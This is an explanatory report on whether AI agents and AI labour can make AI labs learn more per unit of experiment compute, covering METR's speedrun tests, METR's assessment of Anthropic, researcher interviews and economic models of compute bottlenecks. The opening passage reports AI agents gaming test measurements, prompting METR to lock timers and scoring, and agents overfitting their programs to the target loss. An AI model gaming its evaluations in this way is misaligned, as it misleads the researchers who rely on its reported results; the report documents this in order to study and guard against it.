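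If an agent chooses among hundreds of versions of its program by their loss on the same held-out text, some of the apparent gain may apply only to that text. Repeating the runs with new seeds won't reveal this, because the same gain will appear each time. To check, the lab can keep a second set of text hidden from the agent and use it once, at the end. An agent can also fit its program too closely to the target loss, which is 3.28 in the speedrun. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected a change by Opus 4.8 that kept training until the loss reached 3.28, because it was too brittle to be useful elsewhere. The maintainer also rejected a change by GPT-5.5 that stopped updating part of the model when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target.

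Some agents try to game the measurement. After seeing this in early versions of the task, METR moved the timer and the scoring into files the agents couldn't edit. It also checked that the model was untrained when the clock started. The agent's program had to return the model's predictions, and METR calculated the loss from those, so the agent couldn't make up the loss. These safeguards take some engineering but hardly any compute.

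An agent can also pass the official test without cheating and still produce a result of little use. The maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which reduces the speedups to about 0.9% and 0.5%. Similarly, in ordinary programming, a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark. If a lab counts every passed test as a discovery, it will overestimate its agents' information yield.

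Finally, an agent may spend compute rediscovering what others already know. METR started some speedrun attempts from a November 2024 record, and Claude Opus 4.7 added techniques from later records, which it described in its notes as known improvements. METR left these attempts out of its results because they measured memory as well as research ability. It started the main test from a newer record and checked that the models didn't know about later ones.

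Copying a known technique is sensible if the aim is a faster program, but it wastes compute if the agent doesn't know that the lab has already tested it. Before each launch, an agent could search the lab's archive for similar runs, including failed ones. The search costs a few cents and could save the compute for the whole run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of how AI affects a whole lab, which contests and small tests can't show, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers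 and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list of data that also includes the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on a capability score that combines results from many benchmarks. The score grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

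Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

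METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. Taken literally, the estimate implies that without AI the score would be growing about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

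Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help show whether Anthropic learns more from each experiment. Most of the public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

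There are still some reasons to trust the judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also disagreed with the company in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought that models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

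The public report doesn't give a separate figure for how much Anthropic learns per unit of experiment compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because more training compute also makes models more capable. If Anthropic's experiment compute had stayed on its old trend, each unit would then have yielded 2.5 to 3 times as much algorithmic progress, but if the company had used 2.5 to 3 times as much experiment compute as that trend implied, the yield per unit would not have changed. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't settle whether the yield from experiment compute rose. Tadepalli argues that added R&D compute explains much of the acceleration.

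Remarks by Anthropic's researchers fit the idea that AI has increased the number of experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes some of them from METR's report. One researcher said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said AI lets staff try many more experiments at the same time. A third was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

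None of these remarks shows that the yield fell. Ten quick tests can be a better use of compute than one if they are small and the researcher has no idea which of the ten will work. But the researchers were describing faster coding and more experiments, neither of which makes a single run more informative. If compute now limits them, they have more reason to choose experiments carefully than when coding took most of their time.

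Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. The calculation assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and that improvements become harder to find. Staff informally report a figure of about twelve. If the true figure is near ten and the overall pace of progress has only doubled, most of the extra labour has not led to faster progress.

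### Which parts of research Claude does

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, suggests why. Anthropic found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much worse at choosing goals. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. It also reviewed code, ran experiments and investigated failures. In one case it took about two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two or three days.

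People still decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Those decisions strongly affect how much a lab learns from its chips. The company also reported that its staff now had far more ideas and projects than it could pursue, so choosing between them had become more important.

Claude's role has grown since then. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure measures who led the work, so it could rise without any change in how much the lab learns from each experiment.

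Anthropic has tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. It looked at real sessions from early 2026 where researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed different Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

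In all these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one decision in ten and the AI wins at the same rates, its suggestion would be better at about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Letting the AI make every choice would probably waste compute, but asking it for a second opinion could save some, as long as the researcher can tell which suggestions to follow.

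The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, which may have affected both results. When the choice had led to a detour, the judge could see the wasted work, but not whether the AI's untested suggestion would have led to a detour too. When the choice had worked out well, knowing this favoured the researcher. Anthropic could make a more reliable comparison by carrying out both the researcher's choice and the AI's suggestion in a random sample of cases, then comparing their findings and compute use.

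## How large did AI researchers expect the gains to be?

No lab has yet had enough skilled AI labour for compute to be its only constraint, so estimates of what such labour could save rest on expert judgement. The most detailed estimates come from interviews that Forethought published in March 2025. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster research would go with fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better use of resources. For some of these changes, one person expected a 5% gain and another expected a gain of tenfold or more.

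### The thought experiment

The interviews took place in March 2024. Each researcher imagined that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee at their company, with every copy having the same skills as the original but thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour (30 × 30). Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The copies would run on extra chips, so they would not compete with experiments for compute.

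The interviewer first asked about a real project that had taken the researcher at least a month, and how long it would have taken with the copies. The next question was how quickly the company could make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. The interviewer then went through four ways of getting more from limited compute, skipping any the researcher had already discussed. These were bug-free experiments, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments wherever possible, and a better division of chips and staff between teams.

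Forethought's summary mentions early stopping, but it was not on that list, and none of the five gave a figure for it. Some may have counted it as part of better experimental design.

### Five sets of estimates

The table shows how many times as fast each researcher thought the work would go. A "30% speed-up" appears as 1.3, although it could also mean that the work takes 30% less time, which would be 1.43.

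| | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 1.3 | 1.5–2 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1.05 |
| Better design | 1.15 | Less than for bugs | 2–4 | 2–5 | 1.10–1.15 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.05 | More than for bugs | 10 | "Massively speeds things up" | 1.15–1.20 |
| Better prioritisation | 1.2 | About the same as for bugs | 10–100 | "Doesn't matter very much" | 1.05 |
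| One past project | 1.5 | 2–10 | 8–11, possibly far more | 10 | No estimate |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5–3 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.5–10 | 3–10 |

The median answers are much lower than the highest ones. The median is 1.5–2 for bug removal and 1.2 for prioritisation. For experimental design, it is between 1.15 and 2, depending on what Researcher 2 meant.

The ranges for overall progress partly reflect different time spans. Researcher 4 thought the company could make three years' worth of progress in under four months, but would need three or four years to make ten years' worth. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to be greater over the longer span, with three years' worth taking one year and ten years' worth taking one or two. Interviewees gave reasons for both patterns. One expected the easy improvements to run out, after which better algorithms would help less and less without more compute. Another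 expected a new paradigm as important as the transformer within 3–10 years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory research.

The figures for bugs, design and smaller experiments measure how much faster the experimental part of a project would finish, not information yield. Suppose an experiment takes ten days: four to write the code, three to fix bugs and three for the final runs. Without bugs it would take seven days, or 1.43 times as fast. But if fixing the bugs used only an hour of chip time, the lab would save almost no compute, because the chips were running a colleague's experiment the rest of the time.

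This may explain why some of the bug estimates are so high. Removing bugs can make experiments two to five times as fast only if bugs take up 50–80% of the time. In the cluster logs, failed jobs used between 0.3% and just over a third of chip time. Silent bugs would add to that, but 80% is more plausible as a share of researchers' time than of compute.

The question about bugs also assumed that all of them would be removed, though even 900 times as much labour would probably miss some. If bugs spoil 30% of runs, removing every bug multiplies yield by 1.43. Removing 78% of bugs, the share of hard bugs that GPT-6 Astra fixed in OpenAI's test, multiplies it by 1.33.

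### What happens when the factors are multiplied

If the gains were independent, multiplying them would give the combined effect. By Researcher 5's estimates, removing all bugs and designing experiments better would together multiply speed by 1.16 to 1.21 (1.05 × 1.10 to 1.05 × 1.15). By Researcher 4's estimates, they would multiply it by 4 to 25 (2 × 2 to 5 × 5).

Researcher 3's four factors multiply to a speedup of between 400 and 20,000 times, which would cut an eight-month project to between 15 hours and 18 minutes. But Researcher 3's conservative estimate for such a project was three or four weeks, with some chance that it would take only two to seven days. Part of the gap exists because three of the factors apply only to experiments. If experiments took up half of a project and nothing else changed, making them 200 times as fast would only about double the overall speed. The prioritisation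 factor, however, applies to the whole project, and its upper end of 100 is about ten times the speedup implied by the conservative estimate.

Researcher 1's estimates were more consistent. The four factors multiply to 1.9, and the estimate for a whole project was 1.5. The lower figure is plausible if experiments were only part of the work.

Researcher 5's estimates for the four factors multiply to only a 1.4–1.5-fold gain in information yield, yet the same researcher expected overall progress to be 3–10 times as fast. Most of that acceleration would therefore have to come from something else. Interviewees suggested it could come from work that needs little experiment compute, such as better prompts, many specialised versions of existing models, and training data written by the copies.

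Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, noticed the same problem. The interviewees' answers for separate factors typically multiplied to about 14, while their direct estimates of overall progress averaged about 5 (both figures are geometric means). Kokotajlo and Lifland found the gap unsurprising, given how uncertain the questions were and how little time people had spent on them.

Their own forecast had the same problem. They imagined AI systems as good as the best human researcher, but faster and much more numerous, and listed ways these systems could speed up the search for better algorithms. Multiplying their guesses for each gave a factor of 417. They thought this was too high and settled on 25, which they had reached by two other methods.

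### Why the gains overlap

Such products are too high partly because two improvements can save the same compute. Suppose again that bugs make 30% of a lab's runs worthless. If each of these runs uses its full planned compute, removing all bugs multiplies information yield by 1.43.

Now suppose the lab already monitors its runs and stops the broken ones a fifth of the way through. For every 100 planned runs, it uses the compute of 70 + 30 × 0.2 = 76 full runs and still gets 70 valid results. Removing the bugs raises the share of compute spent on valid runs from 70/76 = 92% to 100%, so the same compute produces only 1.09 times as many valid results.

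Compared with the original lab, monitoring alone gives a gain of 1.32x (100/76) and bug removal alone gives 1.43x. Doing both still gives only 1.43x, because monitoring for bugs saves nothing once there are no bugs left. Multiplying the two gains would give 1.88x, which is too high.

Better design and better prioritisation can overlap in the same way. If half of a lab's experiments were pointless, careful designers might notice and cancel them, or managers might put them at the back of the queue. Either would double the yield, but doing both would not quadruple it. A misguided question could even count three times, as a bug, as bad design and as bad prioritisation.

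Other gains do multiply. If a lab can answer the same questions with a tenth of the compute, and also removes bugs that spoil 30% of its runs, it can answer about 14 times as many questions with the same compute. A combined estimate therefore has to compare the same lab before and after all the changes. The interviewees gave each figure separately, and nobody asked them which improvements the lab already had in place.

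### Where the disagreement comes from

The interviewer did not define "bug" when asking about experiments that never have bugs, and several interviewees stressed that the answer depends on the definition. Someone who thinks only of coding errors in large, well-tested runs might reasonably say 5%, while someone who works on reinforcement learning, or who counts every misguided question as a bug, might say 2–5 times. Forethought does not report which definition each person used, so the bug estimates may differ more than the researchers' beliefs do.

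The question about design was also ambiguous. One researcher noted that "deciding what experiments to run" could mean anything from choosing settings for a test of a new optimiser to deciding whether the lab should work on optimisers at all. Another expected substantial speed-ups only once AI matched people at the higher levels of planning. The answers also depend on how close good researchers already are to the best choices, which remains part of the wider dispute over research taste.

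Estimates of the gain from smaller experiments ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher warned that some methods work only at scale, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who has worked on such methods will expect less from small tests than one who mostly compares optimisers. Another researcher thought AI could have "better-calibrated intuitions" than people about what to try at large scale, which would help a lab choose which large experiments to run.

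Researchers also disagreed about how well labs already use their resources. One view was that labs had put a lot of effort into this and had already highly optimised their chip use, especially for large experiments. But one researcher argued that companies waste a lot through poor communication, managers who lack information, and teams whose interests differ from the company's. Copies of the same AI might coordinate better, though the same researcher suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which go ahead despite these problems.

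The question about prioritisation covered staff as well as idle chips, so the estimate of 10–100 times is partly about how companies are organised. More labour could also make coordination worse. One interviewee pointed out that adding engineers can slow a project down, because they create work for each other, such as code to review.

### How much better are the best researchers?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person.

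The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, higher than the 4 times that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. Both companies would have the same compute, so this measures information yield more closely than the speed-ups in Forethought's interviews do.

Real companies already have some of these top researchers, so the gain over today's staff would be smaller. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that replacing the present mix with only top researchers would capture half of the improvement on a multiplicative scale, so they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. The square root of 3.25 is 1.8, which is well above what Researchers 1 and 5 expected from better design and slightly below the ranges Researchers 3 and 4 gave.

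The survey may exaggerate differences in skill. People identify the best researchers largely by their results, which also depend on luck and on how much compute their company gave them. But the gain could be larger if AI becomes better than the best human researcher. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 already used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert, though only on small tasks with clear scores.

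Kokotajlo and Lifland also guessed at the gains from abundant labour, starting with a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They guessed that it would speed up research by a factor of 1.2–2 by wasting less compute, because it could check code before launch, watch runs overnight, end them once the result is clear, and keep chips busier. For an AI that also matched the best researchers at choosing experiments, they guessed a further factor of 1.5–3 from design, debugging and early stopping. They didn't estimate the gain from early stopping separately in either case.

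Informal polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite suggest that even a large gain in information yield might speed up research only modestly. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times as much compute would make research 1.2–2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers, whose work probably needs less compute, gave a median of 1.18 times as fast. A tenfold gain in information yield is equivalent to ten times as many chips for experiments, so the respondents would presumably expect a similarly modest speed-up from it. But they were thinking of their present workload. With 900 times as much labour, they would run out of chips much sooner, and extra compute would help more.

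### Later surveys and forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland's team has since become more cautious about gains before AI can do all of a lab's coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced their earlier models and puts the median arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later. Lower estimates of AI speed-ups before that point account for about two of those years. Counting experiment compute as an input, which the earlier timelines model left out, adds another year. A bug in the old model's code caused part of the earlier optimism.

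More recent interviews involved more people but produced fewer numerical estimates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. Some researchers saw this as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

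Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two thought AI can already produce plenty of good and bad ideas, and that the real difficulty is telling them apart. If they are right, AI labour that only writes and checks code would bring the gains from fewer bugs but few of the gains from better experiments. Neither Field and colleagues nor Epoch AI, in its earlier *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked how large each gain would be. Epoch AI focused on which research tasks AI could take over.

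Field and colleagues also found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Researchers at these companies have seen rapid progress first-hand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join them. All five of Forethought's interviewees had worked at leading companies, so a group of academics might have given lower figures.

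Forecasters who had to give probabilities were less confident of a large acceleration. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) whether AI progress would triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress included both better algorithms and more compute. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

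These forecasts are consistent with the interviews, because the interviewees assumed that AI had automated all the research. When the forecasters imagined AI doing better than people on month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed. But the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether and when AI will be that capable.

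The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes expert opinion as divided. One bottleneck it mentions is the long time researchers need to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Early stopping and smaller experiments could shorten that wait.

### How much weight the guesses can bear

Five interviewees are too few to narrow the range much. If they had been a random sample, the median view among all such researchers would have had a 94% chance (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵) of lying between their lowest and highest answers, which were 1.05 and 5 for bugs. But the sample was not random, because Forethought found the interviewees through its professional networks. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade.

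People may also overestimate how much a speed-up is worth. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) distinguished between doing tasks faster and producing more valuable work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual, even though the project hardly needs one. METR expects people to report larger gains in speed than in value. Participants put the change in the value of their own work at a median of 1.4–2 times. Anthropic's researchers reported a productivity gain of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this figure is probably too high. If people misjudge tools they use every day, their guesses about the effect of 900 times as much labour could be much further off.

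The imagined company was also unusual in three ways. Its AI workers had the same skills as the people they replaced, whereas real AI systems are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. It got the chips to run its AI workers on top of its normal supply, while a real lab has to divide its chips between AI labour and experiments. It used its AI workers for research, but interviewees thought a real company would have many of them earn money for more chips or improve chip design.

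The estimates reflect how wasteful research was in early 2024. Labs have since adopted AI tools that write and review most of their code, so they may already have made some of the gains that the interviewees imagined. But waste may also have increased, because companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024, and the interviewees considered that kind of experiment especially prone to bugs. Even if a researcher gave the same estimate today, such as a 30% gain from removing bugs, it would refer to a different set of bugs.

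## Would these gains remove the compute bottleneck or only postpone it?

A lab that removes bugs, stops runs at the right time and designs better experiments might learn two or three times as much from the same chips. This would speed up its research, but whether research kept speeding up as AI labour became more abundant would depend on how well labour can replace compute once the lab has made the easy savings. Economists have a standard formula for such questions, and much of the debate over a software intelligence explosion is about the value of one number in it.

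### How a fixed input creates a ceiling

The constant-elasticity formula combines two inputs into one output:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are multiples of today's level, so they start at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, Y is an ordinary weighted average, and enough labour could make up for having no compute. As ρ falls, Y depends increasingly on whichever input is scarcer. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so the inputs are complements when ρ is negative.

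If K stays at 1 while labour L grows, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. With ρ at −0.4, for example, 100 times as much labour gives 100^−0.4 = 0.16, and a million times as much gives 0.004. In the limit the labour term vanishes, leaving Y = α^(1/ρ), which is 2^(−1/ρ) if α is 0.5. Progress cannot exceed this value, however much labour is added.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with twice the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
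|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 30 | None |

The value of ρ hardly matters if research labour doubles, but if labour increases 900-fold, the amount in Forethought's interviews, ρ determines whether the pace of research doubles or increases 30-fold.

The ceiling rises in proportion to K, so doubling the number of chips would double it, as would learning twice as much from each chip. But the lab still couldn't get past the new ceiling by adding labour.

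### The comparison with factories

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before algorithms had become ten times as efficient. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

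In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson replied that the source of the tenfold figure was unclear, but agreed that a ρ of −0.4 would cap progress at about six times today's pace. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Davidson gives several reasons why these estimates may not apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. This matters because, as the table shows, very different values of ρ give almost the same result when labour only doubles. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

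Economists also tend to find higher values of ρ over longer periods. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that a factory with too many workers for its machines can't make good use of the extra workers at first, but eventually finds a production method that suits the new mix. An AI lab might adjust much faster, because AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson gives more weight to the objection that the ceilings seem too low. A cap of six would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make algorithms improve seven times as fast as they do now. Davidson thinks a cap below 10 is implausible, and has some doubts about anything below 30. The reasons include better experimental design, early stopping and smaller experiments, which have no clear counterpart in a factory. A washing-machine maker, for example, can't build a thousandth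 of a washing machine to test a new production line.

That reply depends on how large those savings are, which researchers disagree about. Four of the five people Forethought interviewed expected 900 times as much labour to speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 10 or less. Those answers fit a ρ of −0.4 at least as well as −0.2. But overall progress also depends on training compute, which extra labour would not increase, so the interviewees may have expected a larger effect on algorithmic progress alone.

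The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. At a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling is about 20 if α is 0.3 and 2.4 if α is 0.7. Someone who finds a ceiling of six implausibly low could therefore conclude that α is smaller, without changing ρ.

Davidson also points out that the formula describes a process limited by its slowest step, whereas a lab has several routes to better AI and needs only one to work. Some routes, such as building better tools around existing models, may need few large experiments. If compute blocks one route, the lab can move its labour to another.

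Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. The note gives a 10–40% chance that labs could increase their effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, though Davidson calls these numbers very tentative. Effective compute is the actual amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The note also suggests that compute would not be much of an obstacle early on, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown enormously. But with 900 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 30 times as fast if ρ is 0, so limited compute could already reduce the lab's potential speed by two-thirds.

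### One-off savings and harder ideas

A sceptic can accept that labs waste a lot of compute and still expect progress to slow down. Once a lab has removed its bugs and stopped its useless runs, it can't make those savings again. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

Suppose a lab needs four months to double the efficiency of its algorithms, and each further doubling takes twice as many experiments as the one before. If the number of experiments it can run each month stays fixed, successive doublings take 4, 8, 16 and 32 months. If the lab then learns 2.5 times as much from each unit of compute, they take 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8 months. Each doubling comes sooner, but the third still takes longer than the four months the first took without the improvement.

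The reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so doubling their efficiency lets the lab run twice as many experiments. In this example, each doubling also needs twice as many experiments as the last, so every doubling takes 1.6 months. If each needed only 1.5 times as many, it would take 25% less time than the one before, and progress would accelerate. If each needed three times as many, it would take 50% longer than the one before.

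The 2.5-fold gain makes every doubling faster in all three cases, but whether progress speeds up or slows down depends instead on whether the compute needed per experiment falls faster than ideas become harder to find.

It is uncertain how quickly the compute needed for experiments will fall. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of software progress could change by almost a factor of ten if their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Much of the progress may apply only to large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work suggesting that pretraining efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. After five years at those rates, a frontier run would need about a hundredth of its original compute, and a small experiment about an eighth.

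The same paper illustrates an extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising A further has no effect. Better experiments would not help a lab in this position, because it couldn't use the resulting algorithms until it had more chips for training.

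### Counting each gain once

A forecaster can include better experiments in the constant-elasticity formula in two ways. They can multiply K by the gain in information yield, because learning five times as much from each chip is like having five times as many chips. Or they can leave K alone and raise ρ, because careful planning substitutes labour for compute. Forethought offers the same choice for experiments that need less compute as algorithms improve.

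Changing ρ and multiplying compute to represent the same improvement in experiments counts the gain twice. At the factory value of ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7. A fivefold gain in yield alone raises it to 28, and changing ρ to −0.2 alone raises it to 32. A forecaster who made both changes because labour can improve experiments would get a ceiling of 160.

Whether to model a gain as a fixed increase in compute or as a higher ρ depends on whether the gain has a limit. Removing bugs can at most make every run valid, however much labour a lab uses, so it makes sense to treat it as a fixed increase in compute. Raising ρ makes more sense if labs keep finding new ways to save compute as they add labour. Smaller experiments might fit this second case for a while, if labs keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

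Only gains of this second sort, which continue as labour grows, could remove the ceiling. In principle, unlimited labour could do a neural network's arithmetic without a computer. Davidson credits this example to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and doesn't suggest that anyone could do it in practice. AI systems doing the research would themselves run on chips, so a real lab would save no compute.

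Greenblatt uses a simpler rule for today's labs, which Tadepalli quotes:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In this case ρ is 0, so there is no ceiling. If information yield rises fourfold and the gain counts as compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45 = 1.87. Ten times as much labour would speed it up by a factor of 3.5. By this rule, the fourfold gain in yield speeds up progress about as much as tripling the labour would.

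Multiplying the two effects isn't always right. Suppose the lab hires ten times as much AI labour and uses part of it to raise the yield fourfold. Multiplying gives 3.5 × 1.87 = 6.6. But if the exponent of 0.55 already reflects the time researchers spend improving experiments, the correct answer is closer to 3.5.

The exponents are uncertain. A lab that got more progress per dollar from chips than from staff would move money to chips until the returns were equal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that, if labs spend efficiently in this way, each input's exponent should equal its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, its exponent would be about two-thirds, and a fourfold gain in yield would be worth a 2.5-fold speed-up.

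People can also overstate how much labour AI adds. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain. Taken at face value, according to Greenblatt's Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. If it were true, the rule implies that software progress would already be more than twice as fast.

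### An estimate from four AI labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research instead of borrowing it from factories. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used labour and compute between 2014 and 2024, while compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace labour, labs should have responded by using far more compute per employee. If the two are complements, the mix should have changed less. The elasticity, σ, is the slope of this relationship:

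ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, based on 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. At that elasticity, labs use about six times (2^2.58) as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity above 1, abundant labour could keep speeding up progress without more chips.

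Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, instead of raw compute. Flagship models grew so fast that one of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute itself became cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't substitute researchers for experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model, but the margin of error easily includes zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, since they don't increase the number of these experiments.

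The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which experiments a lab needs. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough, raw compute is the better measure and labour can replace much of it.

The data are too weak to give much confidence in either number. Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Experiments may have used far more compute than training. An Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts final training runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed as labs grew. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could then be badly wrong, because assuming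 a fixed ratio in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

Under this assumption, the figures for research compute are just the training compute figures divided by three, but the near-frontier analysis also uses training compute to help explain research compute. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation partly because the same numbers are on both sides, so the close fit is not strong evidence that the model is right.

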